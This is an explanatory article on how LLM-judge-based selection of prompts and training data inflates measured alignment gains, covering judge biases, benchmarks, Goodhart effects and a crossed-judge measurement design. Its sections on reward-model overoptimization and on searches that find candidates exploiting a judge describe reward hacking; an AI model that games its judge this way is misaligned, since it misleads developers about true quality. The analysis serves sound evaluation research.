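# How much alignment gain survives when data selection is tuned against an automated judge

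## What does it mean to select data with an automated judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that scores or compares the answers of other models. People use LLMs mostly for requests that have no single right answer, such as drafting a letter, explaining an error message or planning a trip. A program can't check these answers the way it can check a sum, so a developer who wants to know whether a change has improved a model needs someone to compare the answers. Since 2023, developers have largely used other language models to do this.

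Automated judges were first used to measure the quality of models' answers. Developers soon also used them to choose prompts, worked examples to show the model, and training data. Often they then use the same judge to measure the improvement. Part of the measured gain comes from better answers, and the rest comes from a choice that happened to suit this judge or these test questions. Readers can't separate the two using a table of results.

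### From human raters to LLM judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice of using a language model as a judge and gave it its first systematic test. The paper describes three versions. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading also gives the judge a correct solution to check against. This helps in mathematics, where GPT-4 accepted wrong answers as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. Pairwise comparison picks up smaller differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments, but its scores tend to drift when the judge model changes.

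The argument for using automated judges instead of people was that they save time and money. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A year later Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, put the cost of judging a model on 500 hard questions at about $20. The 80% figure is the usual justification for trusting a judge, but it was measured on answers that had not been selected for their appeal to that judge, as they are when the judge is used to select data.

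### The known biases

A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time can still err in a consistent direction, and those errors then affect which data is selected. Researchers usually name four such consistent errors.

- **Length bias** (or verbosity bias) is a preference for the longer answer whatever its quality.
- **Style bias** is a preference for headings, bold type and bullet lists over the same content in plain prose.
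- **Position bias** is a preference for whichever answer comes first, or second, in the judge's prompt.
- **Own-family bias**, which *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) calls family bias, is a preference for answers from the judge's own line of models.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured these biases in five judges from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the answer the bias would favour minus the share against it, so zero means no bias. Style bias was the largest, ranging from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators who read 30 of the style pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. On length, Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini judges favoured longer answers (0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was close to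 neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.

Tone can also affect an automated judge's scores more than facts do. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed one salient fact in each of a model's answers, and the model's score fell by 13%. When they made the answers sarcastic but kept the facts, the score fell by 96%.

The evidence on position bias conflicts. Soumik found scores of 0.04 or less and considers the problem negligible in current judges, but each test pair consisted of two identical answers. Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that judges call identical answers a tie, while GPT-4 was consistent on only 65% of similar pairs when the order was swapped. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o choose between answers from different models and had to discard about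 half the comparisons because the verdict changed with the order. Some of those changes were probably noise, but order still seems to matter when two answers are close.

Own-family bias is the least settled of the four biases. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers one 25% higher, but they considered their data too limited to draw a conclusion.

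### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

A judged benchmark consists of a fixed list of questions, a judge and, usually, a baseline model whose answers are compared with those of the model being tested. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Three such benchmarks appear throughout the literature on alignment, the work of making models follow instructions and human preferences.

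| Benchmark | Questions | Default judge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | GPT-4 | None when the judge grades single answers |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard (original) | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | An early GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |

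Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 MT-Bench questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories from writing to mathematics. With so few questions, the benchmark often can't distinguish between models. When Li and colleagues compared 20 models, the confidence intervals didn't overlap for 22.6% of pairs on MT-Bench and 87.4% on Arena-Hard.

AlpacaEval started life as a development metric for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Its makers left length uncontrolled because human raters showed a similar preference. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit that preference far beyond anything a human rater would reward. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, responded with a correction. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

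probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term captures how much stronger the model is than the baseline, and the instruction term captures how hard the instruction is. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers and flattens out when the difference is large. Setting the length term to zero after fitting and averaging over the 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would have won had both answers been equally long.

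The length correction makes the win rate much less sensitive to how verbose a model is told to be. GPT-4 Turbo, playing against its own standard answers, scores 50% by construction. Its raw win rate fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. With length control, these rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with the model ranking of Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between answers from anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

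For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues began with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo rated them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and the team sampled 500 from the best topics. The judge writes its own answer first, then rates the pair of answers on a five-point scale, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. An optional style control extends length control to headings, bold type and lists.

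These benchmarks are old by the field's standards, but papers from 2026 still rely on them. *LSC-DPO* (2026), an October paper on preference training, uses AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench as its main tests. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) also uses both, but replaces GPT-4 with GPT-4o as the MT-Bench judge. Newer benchmarks include Creative Writing v3, which *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes as 32 prompts with a Claude Sonnet judge.

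A benchmark's name no longer identifies its judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that the documentation of Arena-Hard v2.0 gives Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official setting, while the code defaults to GPT-4.1. *SPARD* (2026) ran the benchmark with GPT-4o. OpenAI has retired the judge of the original Arena-Hard, so nobody can rerun the older evaluations.

### One pipeline, four kinds of data

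Suppose a developer wants a better system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. She writes twenty candidates and runs the model with each one on Arena-Hard's 500 hard questions. The judge compares every answer with the baseline's, which gives each candidate a win rate. She keeps the candidate with the highest win rate and reports that rate beside the old prompt's.

The selection judge is the judge whose scores determined which data was selected. The apparent gain is the difference between the two win rates, measured by that judge on those questions. It tends to be too large even if the judge has no bias, because the highest of twenty noisy scores has usually been raised by chance.

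Demonstrations are selected with the same loop. A demonstration is a worked question and answer placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. The candidates are sets of demonstrations instead of instructions.

Developers can also use a judge earlier, when they prepare training data. To filter fine-tuning examples, a developer has the judge grade each instruction and answer in a large pool, then trains on the best-scoring part. To make preference pairs, the developer has the judge compare two answers to the same prompt and records the verdict as a label. Training then pushes the model towards the preferred answer. Some developers use the judge's score directly as the reward during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this set-up. In all these cases, the selection judge's preferences reach the model through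 the data, even if that judge never sees a benchmark question.

A second difference is that choosing between prompts relies on an average over hundreds of verdicts, whereas the decision to keep or discard a training example depends on one or two. Yorke held 500 Arena-Hard prompts and both models' answers fixed and reran GPT-4.1 as judge with identical instructions, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the overall score by 0.18 points and changed 38.3% of the outcomes. The changes went in both directions and cancelled out in the average. A judge can therefore be reliable enough to rank two prompts but unreliable at labelling individual pairs.

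### Reusing the questions and reusing the judge

The developer with twenty prompts reused both the questions and the judge when she reported her result. Reusing either can inflate the gain, and the remedies differ. Item overfitting is gain that disappears when she replaces only the questions, and judge overfitting is gain that disappears when she replaces only the judge.

| | Same judge | New judge |
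|---|---|---|
| **Same questions** | The apparent gain | Reveals judge overfitting |
| **New questions** | Reveals item overfitting | Tests for both at once |

A held-out judge is one that played no part in selecting the data. If it and the judge used for selection both give higher scores to bullet lists, but human raters don't, the held-out judge's scores will show a gain that people would not notice. This is a shared judge bias, and the table cannot reveal it when the held-out judge is a model with the same preference.

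The surviving share is the fraction of the apparent gain that remains under a stated independent measure:

surviving share = gain under the independent measure ÷ apparent gain

If a prompt gains 10 points in selection and 6 on fresh questions, the surviving share is 60%. Any statement of the share has to include the measure, because the same prompt might keep only 20% of its gain under another judge. The share can also be negative, when the selected version is worse than the original.

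Most papers appear to report the top-left cell. On the column, which is the choice of judge, Feuer and colleagues observed in 2024 that many papers on training methods and data selection report only or mainly MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and that it was not yet standard practice to vary the judge or combine several, most likely because of cost. The evidence is less direct for the row, which is the choice of questions. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) note in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that scores on such benchmarks have guided numerous accepted conference papers. If a team repeatedly consults a benchmark while choosing a method, its questions no longer provide a fresh test of that method, even if none of them entered the training data.

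Studies can do better with little extra work. *LSC-DPO* narrowed down its main settings on a separate dataset before turning to AlpacaEval 2, then evaluated the same trained models on MT-Bench without further tuning.

*LSC-DPO* also provides rare data for the right-hand column. An earlier study, *SimPO*, released models trained from Llama 3 8B with eight preference-training methods, plus the plain fine-tuned model they started from. *LSC-DPO* reports new scores for these models on the original Arena-Hard questions, with GPT-4.1 replacing the retired judge. The plain model scored 26.4%, the best of the eight 22.4%, SimPO's own method 20.1% and the worst 7.7%. On the v2.0 hard questions, also judged by GPT-4.1, the plain model scored 9.2% and the eight ranged from 0.5% to 7.4%. All eight methods scored below the plain model on both sets, in contrast to their results on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

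Scores can't be compared across the two sets because v2.0 has a stronger baseline, but the rankings can. On the first set, the ranking reversed when the judge changed and the questions stayed the same. That pattern is consistent with judge overfitting but doesn't prove it. A new judge that favors different qualities could produce the same reversal even if nobody had tuned anything to the old one, and the disagreement doesn't show which judge is closer to what people want.

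## Why does selection exaggerate the measured gain?

The reversed ranking of the SimPO models is hard to explain because a win rate combines several influences in one number. A simple model separates them. Whether a candidate is a system prompt, a set of demonstrations or a single answer, the model treats its score as the sum of four parts:

score = q + c + b + e

- **True quality (q)** is what the developer wants to improve.
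- **Shared judge bias (c)** is the points a candidate gains or loses through preferences that many judges have and human raters don't.
- **Judge-specific bias (b)** is the points it gains or loses through preferences peculiar to the selection judge.
- **Noise (e)** is luck, such as questions that happen to suit the candidate, or verdicts that would have gone the other way on a second run.

Each of the four parts is measured relative to the average candidate, so a typical candidate has zero on all of them. A prompt that makes a model use more bullet lists might have q = 0 and c = 2. The developer sees only the total, so when she keeps the candidate with the highest one, she favours candidates that are high on any of the four parts.

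### What the winner's lead consists of

Suppose the four parts are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve). Their variances, which measure how much each part differs between candidates, then add up to the variance of the score. We can calculate how much each part is expected to contribute to the winner's score in three steps.

1. Take a candidate that scores s points above average. Its expected true quality is s × Var(q) ÷ Var(score), and the same formula holds for the other parts. A part that varies more accounts for more of an unusually high score.
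2. The developer chose the winner by its score alone. Once she knows that score, the fact that the candidate won tells her nothing more about its parts, so the formula applies to the winner too.
3. The best of n normal scores lies, on average, a known number of standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). For 100 candidates the number is about 2.51.

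Together these steps give the expected improvement in true quality from picking the best of 100:

expected gain in q = 2.51 × SD(score) × Var(q) ÷ Var(score)

Suppose, for example, that the variances are 4 for quality, 1 for shared bias, 2 for judge-specific bias and 2 for noise. They add up to 9, so the standard deviation of the score is 3, and the winner scores about 7.5 points above the average candidate.

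| Part | Variance | Share of variance | Points in the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality (q) | 4 | 44% | 3.3 |
| Shared judge bias (c) | 1 | 11% | 0.8 |
| Judge-specific bias (b) | 2 | 22% | 1.7 |
| Noise (e) | 2 | 22% | 1.7 |

If the old prompt was as good as the average candidate, the apparent gain is 7.5 points. Fresh questions replace the noise that favored the winner with new noise that averages zero, which leaves 5.9 points, or 78% of the apparent gain. Using a held-out judge on those questions also removes the bias specific to the original judge and leaves 4.2 points (56%). True quality has risen by 3.3 points (44%). A developer who made both checks would still overstate the improvement by a quarter, because the two judges have some bias in common.

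In this model, the winner's expected score rises as the developer tries more candidates. All four parts grow in proportion, so the surviving share does not fall.

| Candidates | Apparent gain | Left on fresh questions | Left with a held-out judge as well | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

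A longer search therefore still pays, even though the exaggeration grows from 1.7 points to 5.4.

The surviving share depends on the variances. If the developer uses four times as many questions, the variance of the noise falls from 2 to 0.5, and the apparent gain drops from 7.5 to 6.9 even though the true gain rises from 3.3 to 3.7. The share also depends on how much the candidates differ in true quality. If the 100 prompts are near-paraphrases and the variance of true quality is only 1, the surviving share falls to 17% with the same judge. Choosing individual training examples is harder still, because one or two verdicts are too few for the noise to average out.

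Adding questions doesn't reduce either bias, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't reveal them. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five sources of answers on about 5,000 prompts, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5's scores as the truth. The 95% confidence intervals around the raw judge averages never contained the true average in 50 repetitions. Those intervals account for noise in the judge's scores but not for the difference between the judge's scale and the truth.

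### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Selecting the option with the highest score exaggerates its lead even when the judge is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows this for decisions in general. Someone who has unbiased estimates of the value of several options and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected shortfall is 0.85 and the choice gains nothing. The shortfall shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to the paper.

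The winner's curse is the same effect in an auction. When several oil companies estimate what a field is worth, the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner tends to overpay. The classic account is *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (Capen, Clapp and Campbell, 1971), which *The Optimizer's Curse* cites. Both curses can inflate the top score on a public leaderboard, because each team submits the best of its own attempts and the team at the top is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

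Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that shrinks each estimate towards the average. In the four-part model, this means multiplying the winner's lead by the share of variance that is true quality, which reduces the lead from 7.5 to 3.3. The order of the candidates stays the same if all the scores are equally noisy. If the developer tested some prompts on 50 questions and others on 500, the first group needs more shrinking and the winner may change. It is hard to know how much to shrink, because one judge's scores on one set of questions can only be used to estimate the total variance. Splitting it into parts requires further measurements with other questions, other judges and people.

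### The kinds of Goodhart effect

AI alignment researchers usually discuss this problem under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the phrase covers, expanding on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

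- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect measure also selects its errors. The four-part model is a case of this, and so are both curses.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. Height predicts skill at basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal. Longer answers may win because they contain more information. Padding an answer adds the length without the information.
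- **Adversarial:** someone with a different aim exploits the measure. Developers who used AlpacaEval's preference for length to climb its leaderboard come close to this.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the regressional kind the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid. The candidate with the highest score is still the best bet, but its score is likely too high. The post suggests choosing with one measure and then estimating the result with a second whose errors are independent of the first's. Scoring fresh questions with the same judge makes only the noise independent, because both biases carry over. Using a held-out judge on fresh questions also makes the judge-specific bias independent, but the two judges' errors still share c.

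The causal kind can arise when a developer notices that the winning prompts produced long answers and tells the model to write more. It does not arise when she only picks among existing prompts, because her choice doesn't change them.

The extremal kind is harder to foresee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates it to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, since a relationship that holds for typical outputs can change abruptly outside their range. Landesberg and Narayan produced an example on purpose. They used ordinary answers from a Llama model to fit a correction that turned the judge's scores into estimates of GPT-5's scores. The correction also worked for a larger model and a different system prompt, but on deliberately unhelpful answers it overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

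### When true quality falls

With four independent normal parts, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same rule for a score made of true reward plus noise. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people will prefer and can do the same job as an LLM judge. In their experiments, true reward rose and then fell as they optimised harder. This contradicts the rule, so they concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. They mainly suspected the extremal kind.

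Correlation between true quality and the judge's error is not enough to make quality rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. Suppose better answers also tend to have features that the judge wrongly rewards or penalizes. The share of the measured gain that is true quality is then the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. This share can be larger or smaller than it would be without the correlation, and it can even be negative, in which case selection lowers quality from the start. But as long as quality and error are jointly normal, the share is the same for ten candidates as for a thousand, so a rise followed by a fall requires a nonlinear relationship between quality and score.

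Heavy tails can cause the bend. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as true value plus an independent error, and examines selecting only the candidates above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper bound, the expected true value of the selected candidates keeps growing. If the error has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true value, their expected true value returns to the average of the unselected candidates, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error on a candidate of ordinary quality.

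*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which case applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a version that does not assume independence.

It is uncertain whether real judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found that scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and Kwa and colleagues expect that errors in practice are not independent of quality. LLM judges usually score on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100, which rules out unlimited errors but not a rare answer that earns top marks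 for the wrong reason.

In another invented example, one candidate in 1,000 contains something that exploits the judge. The judge scores that candidate 20 points above average, although its true quality is 6 points below average. The other candidates are the same as in the earlier example.

| Candidates | Expected apparent gain | Expected change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.9 | +2.3 |
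| 100 | 8.7 | +2.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | −2.2 |

A search through 20 candidates will rarely find an exploit, but one through 1,000 finds at least one 63% of the time and then selects it. Training against a judge, or rewriting prompts in response to its scores, can find exploits much faster than random search because each round builds on what scored well in the last.

### Why a judge that agrees overall can choose badly

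The share of variance in a judge's scores that reflects true quality depends on which candidates the judge compares. Developers typically check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a large set of answers to many different prompts, which overlooks this dependence. Landesberg (2026) showed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that a judge can do fairly well on this check and still be poor at selection.

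The March 2026 study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers to each, all from Llama models. Two answers came from the same 70-billion-parameter model under the same instructions, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger model. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt was selected, with ties broken at random. This is best-of-n selection with n = 4.

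The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the judge's improvement over a random pick divided by a perfect judge's improvement, and it was 21%.

The two correlations differ because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. If all four answers to an easy question deserve about 90 and all four answers to an obscure one deserve about 40, a judge can match the reference closely just by telling the questions apart, but that doesn't help it choose between four answers to the same question. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. Together with the within-prompt correlation,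 these figures imply that only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from telling apart answers to the same prompt.

Ties made the selection worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. For 99% of the prompts, at least two answers shared the top score. Landesberg gives the example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties them all, the pick is random, with an expected value of about 0.74, and selection gains none of the possible improvement. In a trial on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but the rate of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

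Landesberg also proves that if scores are normal and never tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. By that rule, recovery here should be 27%. It is actually 21%, and ties probably account for much of the difference. The four-part model gives the same rule. In the first invented example, the correlation between score and quality is the square root of 4/9, or 0.67. Selection with the actual judge gained 3.3 points, about 67% of the 5.0 points it would have gained with a perfect judge.

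Recovery is the true gain divided by the gain a perfect judge would have achieved, while the surviving share is the true gain divided by the gain the selection judge reported. In the invented example, recovery is 67% and the surviving share is 44%. In Landesberg, selection with the judge missed most of the available improvement, and the judge's scores also overstated the improvement it did find. Landesberg doesn't report a surviving share, but the published figures imply that, within a prompt, each extra point from the judge came with about 0.4 points on the reference scale. If that relationship is a straight line, roughly 40% of the apparent gain survived.

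It is somewhat unclear which models produced these numbers. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge and describes the reference scores only as labels that came with the data. Landesberg and Narayan describe what appears to be the same collection, but with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the source of the reference scores. In a small trial in the later paper, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% on 40 prompts, which also suggests that a weaker model did the main judging. The reference scores therefore probably came from another model, and the 21% may include bias that the two models share.

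Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

All five had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, and recovery stayed close to the within-prompt correlation, as the theory predicts. GPT-5.2's large lead is somewhat suspect because, if GPT-5 wrote the reference scores, the closely related GPT-5.2 would match them partly because the two models have the same preferences.

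The overall correlation is also higher than the within-prompt correlation when the reference is an objective mark of right or wrong. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

A judge can look even better if the validation set contains obviously bad answers. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main comparison, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%. These figures rose because the bad answers increased the variance of true quality, as a wider range of prompts would in the four-part model, and not because the judge had improved. A developer who validates a judge on such a mixture and then uses it to choose between similar answers will greatly overestimate how well it can distinguish them.

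Rescaling the judge's scores does not solve the problem. Fitting them to the reference with a curve that never reverses their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges. It barely changed recovery, because the same answers still ranked highest.

Asking the judge to compare answers directly had mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 of those pairs included an obviously bad answer. When the judge had to compare every pair among four answers, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, on only 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5, on only 40.

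Choosing a system prompt is an easier task for the same kind of judge. Every candidate prompt is tested on the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cancel, and averaging removes much of the noise. In Landesberg and Narayan's study, the raw judge averages ranked 90.9% of pairs of answer sources correctly, although one of the five sources was deliberately bad and therefore easy to rank.

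## How can the surviving share of a gain be measured?

A developer who wants to split a real gain into its parts has to plan her measurements before she selects anything. Fresh questions are enough to measure item overfitting. To measure judge overfitting, she needs two judges. She selects one prompt with each judge and scores it with the other.

### The crossed design

The same procedure works for prompts, demonstrations and training data. For prompts, it has five steps.

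1. **Split the questions before selecting anything.** The search uses the development questions, and the test questions stay untouched until the end. Closely related questions, such as several about one exam case, belong in the same part.
2. **Select with each judge.** Run the whole search once with judge A and once with judge B, using the same starting prompt, development questions and budget.
3. **Add a random-selection control.** Run the search again with the same budget, but keep a random candidate wherever the judge's score would have decided.
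4. **Score everything with both judges.** Have the model answer the test questions with the baseline prompt, both selected prompts and the control, then give the same answers to both judges.
5. **Repeat the searches.** A search can end in a different prompt each time, so one run per judge is not enough.

A randomly chosen prompt serves as the control because rewriting a prompt may help no matter which version the developer keeps. If the prompt selected using the judge gains 5 points and the random one gains 3, the judge's choices account for 2 of the 5 points.

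The two selected prompts and two judges give four gains over the baseline.

| | Scored by judge A | Scored by judge B |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt selected with A** | Same-judge gain | Cross-judge gain |
| **Prompt selected with B** | Cross-judge gain | Same-judge gain |

Judge overfitting is half the difference between the two kinds of gain:

judge overfitting = ½ × (sum of same-judge gains − sum of cross-judge gains)

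In the four-part score model, A's score for the prompt selected with A includes the bias peculiar to A, but B's score for that prompt does not. B's peculiar preferences didn't influence the choice, so they add nothing on average. The difference between the two scores is therefore A's peculiar bias. The prompt selected with B gives B's peculiar bias in the same way, and the formula averages the two biases. If both judges behaved like the one in the earlier invented example, the estimator would give 1.7 points. Shared bias is in all four gains, so it cancels and the design can't detect it.

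Item overfitting needs one more subtraction: the apparent gain on the development questions minus the same-judge gain on the test questions.

Differences in strictness between judges don't affect gains, because strictness shifts all of a judge's scores up or down together and each gain compares two scores from the same judge. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that divides the variation in scores among its sources. This separates strictness from the extent to which judges rank the same answers differently, and only these differences in ranking can produce judge overfitting.

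*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to whole systems instead of single answers, and finds that adding questions does not reduce the disagreement between judges about which system is better. Averaging over two judges halves the error variance from this disagreement. The paper runs every combination three times because a single run can't separate a judge's consistent judgment of an answer from random variation.

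### A worked example from law exams

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed most of this design but omitted the random-selection control and the repeated searches. It used the 2,841 open-ended questions in LEXam, a benchmark drawn from Swiss university law exams in English and German. The baseline was LEXam's own prompt, which follows how law students approach an exam. The two judges were Qwen3-32B, which scores leniently, and DeepSeek-V3, which is stricter.

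In the search method, ProTeGi, a task model answers questions, then an optimizer model writes a criticism of the weak answers and edits the prompt to address it. In this study, the task model was also the optimizer. Elganayni and colleagues used 60 questions to generate the criticism and another 240, with four answers per question, to choose between the resulting prompts. They kept only the best prompt after each of six rounds and used the remaining 2,541 questions for the final test.

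The table gives the four task models' gains on the test questions, in points out of 100. The last column gives the estimator's values, calculated from the published figures.

| Task model | Tuned on Qwen, scored by Qwen | Tuned on Qwen, scored by DeepSeek | Tuned on DeepSeek, scored by DeepSeek | Tuned on DeepSeek, scored by Qwen | Judge overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 | −0.3 |
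| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 | +1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 | −2.6 |
| **Average** | 5.73 | 6.66 | 4.22 | 3.07 | +0.1 |

Dividing each prompt's cross-judge gain by its same-judge gain gives eight shares, ranging from 36% to 179%. Both gains are measured on fresh questions, so the shares already exclude item overfitting. The lowest share belongs to the prompt that DeepSeek's feedback produced for Qwen3-32B, and the highest to the prompt that Qwen's feedback produced for Qwen3-235B. Same-judge gains average 5.0 points and cross-judge gains 4.9, so on average the prompts did about as well with the other judge as with their own. The lowest share alone is therefore not good evidence that most of the gain was judge overfitting.

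Elganayni and colleagues read the results differently. They point out that, for all four task models, prompts tuned on the lenient judge gained more under the strict judge than prompts tuned on the strict judge gained under the lenient one. They conclude that strict feedback leads to "judge-specific overfitting" and advise developers to tune on lenient judges.

The prompts tuned on Qwen's feedback mostly scored higher than those tuned on DeepSeek's, whichever model was the judge. With Qwen as judge, they scored higher for all four task models. With DeepSeek as judge, they scored higher for three and 0.8 points lower for the fourth, gpt-oss-120b. If DeepSeek's feedback had fitted prompts to DeepSeek's own scoring, those prompts should have scored best with DeepSeek as judge, but they did so for only one task model. The prompts tuned on Qwen's feedback may simply be better, or both judges may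 reward something in them that a lawyer would not.

The asymmetry also comes partly from a difference between the judges. Gains were larger on DeepSeek's scores than on Qwen's, by an average of 0.9 points for prompts tuned on Qwen and 1.1 points for prompts tuned on DeepSeek. We would expect this if DeepSeek's scores rose about a point more for any improved prompt and neither judge had been overfitted. Of the 3.6-point gap between the two directions of transfer, about 2.5 points come from the difference between the prompts and about 1 point from the difference between the judges.

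The wording of the prompts is the best evidence for the authors' view, but it suggests a different kind of overfitting. Prompts tuned on DeepSeek accumulated narrow rules, such as which articles of the Swiss criminal code to ignore in a defamation case, and some invented legal terminology. Prompts tuned on Qwen gave more general instructions, such as sorting questions by type before choosing an approach. A rule about particular articles is item overfitting, because it fits particular development questions and should fail on fresh ones whichever judge scores them. Strict feedback may well have made this worse, which would explain why the DeepSeek-tuned prompts did less well under both judges. The advice to tune on a lenient judge could therefore be right for these two judges, even though the stated reason is probably wrong.

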